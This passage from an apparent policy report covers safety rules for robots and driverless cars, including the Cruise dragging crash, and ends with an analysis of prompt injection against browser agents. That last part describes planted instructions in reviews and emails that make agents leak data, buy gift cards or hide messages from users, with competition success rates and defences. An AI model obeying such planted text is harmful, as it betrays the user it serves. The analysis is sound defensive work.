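*Harnessing Embodied Agents* proposes putting such checks in a separate layer between the planner and the robot. The planner can only request a named skill, such as "grasp object", which comes with a list of its preconditions, permissions and risks. The layer first checks whether the robot may use that skill in its current setting. It then allows the request, modifies it, refuses it or refers it to a person. While the robot moves, a monitor watches for violations, and a recovery component can pause the task, retry it or return the robot to a safe state. For example, if a robot is fetching something from a shared workspace, the layer might reduce its grip force and speed at the start, and pause it when someone comes near.

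Qin and colleagues tested this on a simulated arm with a mobile base, in 1,000 randomised trials. Half of the trials included an attempt at an unauthorised action. In the other half, something went wrong, such as excessive force or a person coming too close, during an action the layer had allowed.

| Method | Unauthorised actions blocked | Violations detected during the action | Successful recoveries |
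|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Checks inside each skill | 60% | 35% | 58% |
| RoboGuard-style check before acting | 96% | 0% | 38% |
| Full governance layer | 96% | 61% | 91% |

The layer blocked unauthorised actions no better than a RoboGuard-style filter. Its advantage came after the action had started, when a filter that has already approved the plan can no longer intervene.

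The 61% detection rate is weak evidence of how well a real monitor would work, however. The simulation gave the monitor a fixed chance of noticing each violation, which depended on the setting and averaged 60%, so the result is close to the number the researchers put in. When they raised the chance to 100%, the monitor detected 96% of violations and no unsafe action continued. They explain that a more sensitive monitor would raise more false alarms, but the published comparison does not measure these, so it gives no reason to choose a less sensitive one.

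The monitor detected only 25% of cases in which a person came too close, mainly because it looked for people only in the setting meant for shared spaces, one of four in the test. That design may be reasonable in an empty simulation, but people sometimes enter other spaces unexpectedly. By contrast, a factory scanner that protects workers runs all the time and must meet a set performance level.

The layer also needs a planner that requests separate skills. Many newer robot models turn camera images directly into continuous movement, so the layer has no "grasp object" request to inspect. Qin and colleagues suggest limiting the movements of such robots instead, which is closer to how existing safety functions work. The checks took less than a millionth of a second in simulation and would probably remain fast enough on a real robot.

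A crash of the layer itself is a harder problem because, by default, all actions then halt. This is sensible for the simulated arm and wheeled base, but it could make a humanoid fall, which the layer is supposed to prevent. The experiments included no physical robots and no simulated robot that had to balance. They also simulated human approval with random answers, so they show that the layer waits for permission but not that people would give it wisely.

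### Whether rules should wait for standards

The case for waiting is that nobody yet knows what many of the limits should be. A legislator can require a humanoid to "stop safely", but engineers have to work out how quickly it should kneel, how to test this on a slippery floor, and how often it may fail. Manufacturers and safety engineers are debating these details in ISO's working group. If a government fixed the answers too early, it might rule out better designs or approve a test that does not measure the real danger. A quick rule can also affect companies unevenly. In a survey of 14 robotics firms that Le Fil Robotique describes, six expected the FCC's restriction to help them, six expected it to hurt them and two expected no effect.

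Robots are already in use, but the standards will take years. If shipments in 2026 match the projection, they will be more than 30 times the 2024 figure, while ISO 25785-1 will not be ready until about 2028 even if it stays on schedule. The standard also excludes households, so waiting for it would not help them. Research will not necessarily fill the gap either. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that standards lag behind the technology and that researchers pay less attention to standards than to physical safety.

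China has chosen a compromise, introducing voluntary performance standards first and mandatory safety standards later. E Lei told Beijing Daily that older industries usually wrote standards after mass production had begun, whereas China wanted to guide humanoid makers from the start. The approach gives companies early notice, but the first humanoids may reach homes before the mandatory standards are in place.

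Governments could also adopt a few simple rules now, without waiting for unfinished standards. They could require companies to report injuries and falls, keep logs, and keep people out of reach of a falling robot unless the company has shown that the robot can lower itself safely. The last rule would be easy to follow in a fenced factory area. In most homes, it would exclude a full-sized humanoid until its maker had solved the emergency-stop problem, but companies could still sell a light robot or one on a stable wheeled base.

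## Driverless cars: permits, incident reports and the Cruise case

Driverless cars have a longer record of public regulation than any other embodied agent. California passed its first law on testing them in 2012 and has allowed tests with nobody at the wheel since 2018. Regulators call the technology that does all the driving an *automated driving system* (ADS). In 2023, Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, held California permits to carry paying passengers in cars without drivers. It lost them after a crash. The case shows how a safety manoeuvre can injure someone and how much regulators depend on what companies tell them.

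### The crash of 2 October 2023

Cruise commissioned one investigation from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and another from the engineering firm Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines their findings into a single timeline. At 9:29 pm, an empty Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light in San Francisco. After the light turned green, a pedestrian started across the far side of the junction against the signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The times below count from the moment the Cruise car first touched her.

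| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.7 | Cruise's software predicts that she will cross the car's lane, and the car keeps accelerating |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
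| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over with her underneath |
| 5.8 | The software detects that a wheel is slipping and begins to slow the car |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good |

The car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph, and she suffered serious injuries. The Nissan's driver fled.

Exponent found that the Cruise car could have avoided hitting her if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. The braking formula from the aircraft section gives a similar answer. The car was travelling at 8.2 m/s and she was 6.55 m away. Hard braking at 7 m/s² would have stopped it in about 4.8 m, which leaves 1.7 m, or 0.2 seconds, for the brakes to respond. Few human drivers could react that fast, but quick reactions are supposed to be an advantage of driverless cars. By then the software was tracking her only intermittently, and the car eventually braked because something was in the road ahead.

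### Why pulling over caused harm

After a collision, Cruise's software either kept the car still or pulled it out of traffic, depending on where the impact was, how severe it seemed and who else was involved. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) explains that the software wrongly classified this impact as a side collision and so pulled the car over. Pulling over is meant to achieve a *minimal risk condition*, the industry's term for a stable stop that reduces the chance of another crash.

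Pulling over is sensible after a scrape along the side, since a car left in a traffic lane can cause another collision or block an ambulance. San Francisco officials had complained for months about driverless cars doing this, and Koopman suggests that the criticism may have encouraged Cruise to move its cars quickly. In Simplex architecture terms, pulling over was a backup that did not work in every state where the software might trigger it. Exponent identified no hardware or software fault as a source of the crash. The car carried out the manoeuvre as designed, but with a wrong estimate of where the pedestrian was. The car's body hid much of her from its laser sensors, and although a side camera showed her legs, the software did not recognise them.

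Cruise's remote assistance staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds and could see and hear what had happened. By then, the car was already moving again, because it had waited only a twentieth of a second after stopping. Koopman recommends a brief wait for remote help after any collision. The case for this is very strong, since the wait would usually just block a lane for a few more seconds. The car's check for wheel slip did help, since without it the car might have gone on for up to 100 feet.

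### What Cruise disclosed

At 3:45 the next morning, someone wrote in Cruise's crisis channel that the car had moved forward with the pedestrian beneath it. More than 100 people at Cruise knew this by the time the company was talking to regulators and reporters. City officials saw the full video that day and discussed the dragging, but reporters saw a version that ended at the impact. Cruise left the dragging out of its first written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, and out of its ten-day report on 11 October.

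California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the permits, said that Cruise had not disclosed the dragging at their meeting on 3 October and that the DMV learned of it later from another agency. Quinn Emanuel attributed the omission partly to a poor internet connection while Cruise was showing the video. The law firm did not interview DMV staff, and Smith (2024) points out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that its clients include both Cruise and General Motors. Even so, the firm's report blamed poor leadership at Cruise and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators.

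The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise paused its whole driverless fleet two days later. The chief executive resigned, the company dismissed nine other executives, and in December it laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million under an NHTSA consent order over its incomplete reports. It also paid $112,500 to California's utilities commission and a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report. These penalties were small for a General Motors subsidiary. Losing the permits was far more serious, because Cruise never regained permission to operate without a driver, and General Motors withdrew its funding in late 2024.

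### Permits and operating domains

An *operational design domain* is the conditions a company has designed its system to drive in, such as particular districts, road types, speeds, hours and weather. California ties each permit to the domain the company declares. This resembles the coverage rule for aircraft autopilots.

Before 2026, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, so it had trouble responding to moderate problems. In August 2023, after Cruise cars had blocked emergency crews and one had collided with a fire engine, the DMV negotiated a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet. Revised rules that the state adopted on 28 April 2026 let the DMV impose such limits without the company's agreement. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists restrictions on fleet size, location, speed and weather. The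 separate permits that robotaxi companies need from the utilities commission have not changed, according to Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026).

The new rules also require companies to test with a safety driver and then without one before they apply to carry the public. Cars must complete 50,000 miles in each phase, and heavy trucks 500,000. The 50,000-mile requirement can screen out very bad systems, but it can't show that a car drives as well as a person. Human drivers in the cities where Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, operates have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, so an average human driver would probably cover 50,000 miles without one. If a driverless car does the same, its true rate could still be as high as 60 per million miles at the 95% confidence level, about 16 times the human rate.

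Driverless cars that stop safely can still endanger the public if many of them stop at once. During a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. City dispatchers phoned the company 31 times to get cars moved and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Companies must now answer emergency officials within 30 seconds and direct their cars to leave a closed area within two minutes of an official's message. Police can also issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, but the rules don't specify a penalty.

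### Crash reports under the Standing General Order

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required named companies to report crashes in which an automated system was driving at the time or in the previous 30 seconds. Under the current version, described in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (NHTSA, 2026), a company has five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag or involves a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. The order covers both automated driving systems and driver assistance systems, which steer and brake while a person supervises. For automated driving systems, companies must also report any crash after which a vehicle needs towing, and file monthly reports of many minor crashes.

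NHTSA justifies the difference by the ADS's "more extensive control authority" over driving. Here a regulator clearly asks for more from a system because it has more autonomy. The extra requirement is for information and doesn't by itself restrict what the car can do.

The Cruise case showed that a company's incident reports can omit important facts, and the current order still relies on companies' own reports. NHTSA has extended the one-day deadline that applied in 2023 to five days, which gives companies more time to establish the facts. But Cruise's ten-day report also omitted the dragging, so lack of time was not the main problem. NHTSA has declined to require independent verification of reports, arguing that it would delay them and that the agency can compare them with police records, complaints and news coverage.

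Omissions are also common in ordinary reports. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to classify the written accounts that companies file. In at least 18% of the crashes where an airbag deployed, the written account didn't mention the deployment, although the company had recorded it in a separate field. Specific questions with fixed answers therefore seem more reliable than a request to describe what happened. The form could ask whether the car moved after hitting a person.

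In May 2026, NHTSA was seeking approval to keep its crash-reporting order for another three years, and it plans to turn the order into a regulation. California will require the same crash reports even if the federal government stops doing so. The state has replaced its reports on how often the automated system disengaged with data on system failures, cars immobilised in traffic and total miles driven. Companies that are still testing must also report hard braking.

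### Safety cases and UL 4600

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. UL 4600, which the American standards organisation UL first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case for a vehicle without a human driver should cover. The developer must argue that it has dealt with each relevant hazard, have someone independent assess the argument, and keep checking it against data from the road. The standard doesn't prescribe a driving test with a pass mark.

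The developer breaks a broad claim, such as "the car poses no unreasonable risk in this city", into narrower ones it can support. One might be that the car never moves after a collision until it has located everyone nearby. The evidence could include tests with dummies under the bumper, maps of the sensors' blind areas and records of how quickly remote staff respond. An assessor who looked for this evidence at Cruise might have found the problem before anyone was hurt.

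The main weakness of a safety case is that the people writing it may dismiss a hazard as too unlikely to include. According to Koopman, Cruise staff called it "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical" to expect the car to track a pedestrian through such a collision. A person ending up under a car is a foreseeable result of many crashes, although engineers could not have predicted the exact sequence.

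UL 4600 is voluntary, but safety cases are becoming compulsory. California now requires one as part of the permit process, and the new UN rules also rely on them. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) contrasts this approach with a single performance threshold. Safety cases give companies more flexibility, but regulators need enough expertise to recognise a bad argument.

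### Recalls of software

A recall is a company's formal notice to NHTSA that a product has a safety defect, with a plan to fix it. For software, the fix is usually an update. In November 2023, Cruise recalled the collision detection software in 950 driverless systems, all of which had the defect. The company said that with the update, the car would have stayed where it was on 2 October.

Every car ran the same software, so the whole fleet had the defect, which is a risk that human drivers do not pose. But one correction can also reach every car. Companies could often make such corrections without telling anyone, but a recall creates a public record that others can check. Cruise's report, for example, describes the defect as affecting collisions with someone "positioned low on the ground", whereas its remote staff had seen the pedestrian on the car's bonnet. If engineers had tested the update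 only with people lying in the road, they might have missed collisions like this one.

A later recall shows why regulators should keep monitoring driverless cars after a software update. In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in just over 3,000 cars because they could drive past school buses that had stopped with their lights flashing. The school district in Austin, Texas, had already reported further violations after an earlier update meant to fix the problem.

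### The UN regulation

In June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted two sets of rules for automated driving. One is UN Regulation No. 185, for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise each other's approvals. The other is a Global Technical Regulation, which countries outside that system, including the United States, can use as a basis for their own rules. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, fit a data recorder and monitor the cars' performance after sale. The automated driving system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver.

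Regulation No. 185 has not yet entered into force, although UN News expected the rules to do so about a month after the vote. In a formal notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave member countries six months to object. The regulation will take effect around 30 January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. The FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, supports the rules but sees them as the beginning of a framework rather than final proof that the technology is safe (FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026)).

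### How driverless and human injury rates compare

The largest comparison comes from Waymo, whose cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The rates below are per million miles.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

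Waymo's crash data come from its reports under the Standing General Order and include crashes regardless of fault. The human rates come from police records and mileage data for the same areas. Waymo excludes motorways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

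Waymo's percentages imply about three serious crashes, compared with 58 for human drivers over the same distance. Chance could easily explain a difference between three and six crashes, but not one this large. Deaths are too rare for a useful comparison. At the average US rate of around 40,000 deaths in 3.2 trillion miles, human drivers would have had only three or four over Waymo's distance.

Driverless cars may injure fewer people partly because they often have nobody inside. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty car. Among the more serious crashes, 28% of those with driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66% of those with human drivers. For occupied driverless cars the figure was 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that set off airbags also fell by 82%. This is a good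 answer, but it doesn't show exactly how much of the reduction in injuries comes from better driving.

The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars. A study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles accounted for the cars' age by comparing Waymo with human drivers in newer vehicles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that injury claims were still 90% lower. Waymo collaborated on that study, but Jang also cites the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund, which found that Waymo's cars were involved in 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police.

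There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers on the same city streets. The evidence doesn't cover snow, which these cities rarely have, or other companies. Most other companies don't publish their mileage, so outsiders have to estimate it. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that US autonomous vehicles had 5.4 incidents involving injury or property damage per million miles in 2025, down from 9.4 in 2024. For the 2025 figure, it extrapolated the industry's total mileage from Waymo's announcements and two very different estimates of Waymo's share, 49% and 68%.

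### The cost of delay

If driverless cars are safer than people, rules that slow them down will cause injuries. Waymo cites a study by the research organisation RAND, which found that releasing cars when they are only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much better ones. At Waymo's current crash rates, having people drive 100 million miles instead of its cars would mean about 310 more injury crashes, including about 20 with a serious injury or death.

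Any rule that demands statistical proof of safety before release faces a serious objection. To show that its cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers do, a company would need to drive about 800,000 miles without one. It would need about 14 million miles for crashes with serious injuries and roughly 240 million for deaths. Hardly any company could drive that far without first putting a large fleet on public roads.

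But regulators did not have Waymo's present record when they first had to decide about Waymo, and they have no comparable record for its newer competitors. Cruise also had advanced sensors and expressed confidence in its cars. A small fleet in a limited domain exposes fewer people while evidence accumulates, and the regulator can expand the domain if results are good. This approach causes some delay, which is probably acceptable for a new system but hard to justify for one with a good record over hundreds of millions of miles.

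Crash reporting causes much less delay than permits do. NHTSA estimates that complying with its reporting order takes 19,208 hours a year, or about 175 hours for each of the 110 companies it expects the order to cover. The reports supply the crash data behind Waymo's claim to be safer than human drivers. They would be more useful if they included mileage, but NHTSA has declined to collect it routinely because the order's purpose is to find defects. Driverless car companies already know how far their cars have driven, so reporting it would probably add little work.

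## Browser agents and instructions hidden in web pages

A browser agent reads pages written by strangers, some of whom want to take control of it through prompt injection, whereas pedestrians and other drivers mostly try to stay out of a driverless car's way. The agent sees each page as text or a screenshot and operates it roughly as a person would. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, points out that an attacker who influences a browser agent can exploit its ability to open addresses, fill in forms, click buttons and download files.

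### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a user asks a browser agent to buy a kettle for under $40, and an attacker has planted an instruction in a customer review. The table compares what that instruction could cause through the agent and through a chat model that only summarises the page.

| Step | Browser agent | Chat model that summarises |
|---|---|---|
| Reading pages | Picks a worse kettle or opens the attacker's site | Recommends a worse kettle |
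| Filling in forms | Types the user's address and phone number into the attacker's form | Suggests that the user visit the attacker's form |
| Using the account | Reads past orders or changes the delivery address | Nothing, unless the user has pasted in account details |
| Paying | Buys gift cards and sends the codes to the attacker | Nothing, unless the user follows bad advice to pay |

A browser agent and an AI system that only summarises web pages are almost equally exposed to hidden instructions when they read a page. The difference in risk grows when the agent fills in a form, because the agent may act before the user can review what it is doing. A user who sees a strange link in a summary can still decide not to click it.

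The gap is widest once the agent has access to the user's accounts. Since 1995, browsers have enforced the *same-origin policy*, which stops one website from reading another's data. A script on the kettle shop's page cannot read the user's webmail in the next tab, but an agent with access to both tabs may be able to. Researchers at the University of Washington tested seven browsers with built-in agents in early 2026. Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026) reports that in four of them, an instruction planted on one page could make the agent read data from another site. The result for the other three suggests that browser makers can avoid at least this form of the attack.

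A browser agent that can make payments can also cause financial losses that may be hard to reverse. A bank can often refund a card payment, but it can rarely recover a gift card's value after someone has spent it.

The chat model's column is accurate only if the app around the model cannot act. Some chat apps load images automatically. If a planted instruction makes the model include an image whose web address contains private text from the conversation, the app sends that text to the attacker when it loads the image, even though the model has only written an answer. An operator who wants to treat a summariser as an analytical system should therefore check what the app does with the model's output.

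### Why models confuse data with instructions

A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of the web page as a single sequence of text, and it processes all of it in the same way to predict what comes next. Developers mark where each part begins and train the model to give the user's request priority over text from a web page. The trained model strongly tends to do this, but nothing in its design prevents the page from changing what the model does.

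Databases used to have a similar problem. An attacker could type a command into a form's surname field, and the database would run it. Programmers largely solved this by sending their own command separately from the surname, so the database never treats the surname as a command. Nobody has found an equivalent for language models, because a page is useful to a model only if its text can influence the model's output.

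Perfect labels would not be enough either, because the agent should follow some of the instructions on a web page, such as "enter your postcode" and "choose a delivery date" at a checkout. The agent has to judge which instructions serve the user's purpose, and an attacker can write one that appears to serve it.

OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. In June 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology announced a proof that extends the logic of the mathematician Kurt Gödel to AI (NIST, 2026). The agency says this supports continuously monitoring and updating the security of AI systems. Such arguments are a good reason not to expect a permanent fix, but they don't show how often attacks succeed.

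### The Gray Swan competition

In late 2025, the security firm Gray Swan held a public competition to test how easily AI agents can be hijacked by instructions hidden in the content they read. It worked with the UK AI Security Institute, several AI developers and the part of NIST then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people competed for a share of $40,000 in prizes and made 271,588 attempts to hijack 13 models. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded, including at least one against each model.

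The competition had 41 scenarios. The agent used tools such as email in 18, wrote code in 15, and operated a screen with a mouse and keyboard in eight. The screen scenarios are the closest to a browser agent's work. They included booking systems and approval pages, with the planted text in places such as sidebars and adverts.

An attack succeeded only if the agent carried out a specific harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, hid this from the user. In one example, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A marketing email contains instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user sees an ordinary summary and misses the deadline. A model that could only summarise would leave the message marked as unread, but the user might well miss the deadline anyway.

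Attackers' success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across all models, the rate was 4.8% for tool use, 3.1% for operating a screen and 2.5% for coding. When Gemini 2.5 Pro operated a screen, the rate was 16.2%. A model's ability did not reliably predict its security. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on a test of difficult science questions, but attackers succeeded 4.8% of the time against Kimi K2, compared with 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

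These rates understate how often the agents did something harmful, because they mostly leave out attacks that the user could have noticed. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those cases also met the other criteria, such as concealment. For Opus 4.5, only 24% of the harmful cases met the other criteria, which implies that it took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts, or four times its headline rate. A user who noticed an attack afterwards could undo some actions, such as marking an email as read, but could not take back a password that the agent had already sent.

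In other ways, the competition tested the models more harshly than ordinary use would. Attackers could see the conversation so far and knew which action to aim for. The organisers asked developers to switch off their extra filters, and most of the models ran without the step-by-step reasoning that seemed to make Kimi K2 more secure. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single planted text.

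The researchers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks against every model. The 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5, the most secure model, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against the others, so an attack that defeats Opus 4.5 probably works on most other models. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, succeeded against Opus 4.5. One template, which presents the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel, worked on nine models and in 21 scenarios with small changes to the wording. An operator who uses several companies' models as a precaution may still be vulnerable to a single attack.

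The models in the competition date from 2025, but the competition now runs in repeated rounds. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists rounds up to August 2026 and describes a new three-week contest against agents in the software that companies use to run them. The new contest should better show the risk to customers, because it tests the protections around a model as well as the model itself.

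### Attack rates for 2026 models

Developers' own figures have improved quickly. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic reported that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios. In a broader Gray Swan test, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's safety report on Opus 5 lists resistance to prompt injection among the model's largest gains in agent safety.

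The browser result is excellent, but even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real web pages, up to 2.3% of pages could still be vulnerable, at 95% confidence. Attackers also adapt, and Dziemian and colleagues note that newer attacks have easily beaten defences whose designers had reported that no attacks succeeded.

Defences against prompt injection have not improved steadily. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* summarises an outside review which found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking such attacks. The reviewers complained that Anthropic disclosed this beneath a reassuring headline, and they found similar declines in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5.

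Published rates are also becoming harder to interpret. When a filter blocks a request to Fable 5.1, the older Opus 4.8 can answer in its place, and Anthropic includes this fallback in its injection tests. This makes the tests more realistic for customers, but the resulting rate applies to the two models and the filter together, so a company that uses the same model with different safeguards can't assume it will get the same rate.

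Buyers often can't compare how well different developers' agents resist prompt injection. In spring 2026, the technology news site VentureBeat reviewed what four developers had published. Anthropic gave injection results for tool use, coding, operating a computer and browsing, including some for repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for known attacks on GPT-5.5 through its connectors, which link the model to outside services. Meta used a public benchmark of 97 agent tasks, and Google published no injection results for Gemini 3. A regulator could fix this fairly cheaply by requiring every company that sells a browser agent to report results on a common test.

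### From one exposure to a hundred

The risk from repeated attacks compounds, as an agent's errors do over a long task. If each attack independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. This is why PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* calls Anthropic's reported 1% rate a meaningful risk.

Published tests with repeated attempts show a slower rise than the formula predicts. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Those for Opus 4.6, which was operating a screen without safeguards, come from VentureBeat.

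| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Almost 100% |

This is probably because attacks nearly always fail in some scenarios and succeed quickly in others, so an attacker gains little by retrying a difficult one. A browser agent in ordinary use visits many different pages, so its exposures are probably closer to independent than those in the tests. The 63% figure is a reasonable estimate for an agent that meets 100 unrelated attacks, each with a 1% chance of succeeding, but it overstates the risk from one attacker who tries 100 times on the same page.

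Most pages contain no attack. Suppose, for illustration, that one page in 1,000 has a planted instruction and that the agent reads 20 pages for each purchase. A user who makes 100 purchases would meet about two attacks. If 1% of attacks succeed, that user would have a 2% chance of a hijacking, while a company whose agents make a million purchases would expect about 200 hijackings. An individual might reasonably accept this risk per purchase, but the company should work hard to reduce it.

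### Defences and what they cost

An *isolated browser* runs apart from the user's own and has none of its cookies, saved passwords or open tabs. An attacker who hijacks the agent therefore can't use it to read the user's webmail. But the agent also has no saved address or member's discount, and if the shop requires an account, the user must log in before the agent can buy anything. After that, isolation still protects the user's other accounts, but not the one with the shop.

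A list of permitted sites limits where the agent can go and so where it can send stolen data. It also prevents the agent from finding a cheaper kettle at an unlisted shop. Hostile text can still reach the agent through the reviews, adverts and sellers' descriptions that outsiders write on permitted sites. An attacker might also use a permitted site to collect data, for example by making the agent post the user's address in a public review.

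Separating the component that reads from the one that acts gives a stronger guarantee against planted instructions. One model sees only the user's request and plans the steps in advance, such as finding kettles, comparing prices and ordering the cheapest suitable one. A second model reads the pages but has no tools and can only fill in blanks in the plan, such as a price or a delivery date. A planted instruction can make a price wrong, but it cannot add a step that opens the user's email.

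This design makes agents somewhat less useful. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues tested a version called CaMeL on the public benchmark that Meta uses. It completed 77% of the tasks with a security guarantee, compared with 84% for an undefended system. Operating a screen is harder to plan in advance because the next step usually depends on the result of the last click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), Foerster, Mullins and colleagues adapted the design to agents that operate a screen and retained at most 57% of leading models' performance. They also found that an attacker could still alter buttons and menus to make an agent follow the wrong branch of its plan.

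Filters interfere less with the agent's work. They scan incoming text for likely attacks or, as in Microsoft's "spotlighting", mark it as untrusted. Anthropic tested its browser extension against an attacker who combined known techniques and found that improved safeguards cut the attack success rate from 8.0% to 1.4% for Opus 4.5 and from 12.0% to 2.4% for Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Attacks succeeded much less often against the smaller model with the improved safeguards than against the larger one without them. However, filters can also flag harmless pages. If a filter wrongly flagged 1% of them, an agent that read 20 pages per purchase would be interrupted in nearly one purchase in five.

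Asking the user to confirm each payment prevents the most obvious loss, and confirming the purchase of a kettle takes only a few seconds. But the competition's attackers specialised in making an agent's final message look normal. If the agent writes the confirmation message itself, a hijacked agent could describe a gift card as a kettle. Ordinary software should therefore take the seller, amount and delivery address directly from the checkout and show them to the user. Confirmation also comes too late to protect data that the agent gave away while shopping.

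These defences work quite well together when an agent is buying a kettle. The agent can compare shops in an isolated browser, then ask the user to log in and confirm at the end. The defences suit a request to "deal with my inbox" much less well, because the agent needs private messages, text from strangers and the ability to send replies all at once. An operator may have to choose between an agent that only drafts replies and one that can send them but remains vulnerable to hidden instructions.

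### Why a monitor for websites is harder to build

Runtime assurance needs an accurate model, a measurable definition of safety and a reliable backup, all of which are hard to provide for websites. Nobody can predict a website's behaviour as well as Auto GCAS predicts an F-16's path. Clicking "Continue" may open a delivery form or place the order, depending on code on the shop's server, which the shop can change at any time.

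It is also hard for a monitor to tell what an action means from clicks and keystrokes. *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving the browser a map of each website that links them to actions such as placing an order. The browser can then block an action however the agent tries to perform it. The approach is promising, but someone has to write an accurate map for every site and update it when the site changes.

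Safety is difficult to define because the same clicks can be right or wrong. An order for two kettles is correct if the user wants two, but wrong if instructions planted in a review made the agent double the quantity. Stopping is usually a good backup before the agent has submitted anything, but later it can leave a task half finished. For example, an agent changing a flight might have cancelled the old ticket but not yet bought the new one. Stopping also can't recover an address that the agent has already sent.

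The environment may also be hostile. An attacker who discovers what a monitor checks can rewrite the page to avoid detection, whereas the ground does not change shape to exploit a gap in a terrain database. Test results for web agents therefore become outdated even if the agent and the monitor stay the same.

Some limits are still easy to measure and enforce. The user could give the agent a single-use card with a $40 limit, and the card company would refuse any larger charge, whatever the agent had read. Like the scanner around a factory robot, this limit works without anyone knowing the agent's plan. But it would not stop the agent from buying a bad kettle or giving away the user's address. Following the coverage rule for aircraft autopilots, a sensible way to use such limits might be to let the agent act alone only where a monitor and a backup exist, and require approval everywhere else.

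### Amazon v. Perplexity

Website owners can also object to agents altogether. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser has an agent that can shop through a customer's Amazon account. Amazon alleged that the agent used its store without authorisation and disguised itself as an ordinary browser. Perplexity argued that the agent acts for the customer, with the customer's permission. In March 2026, a federal judge in California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, reasoning that a customer's permission was not the same as Amazon's. An appeals court soon put that order on hold.

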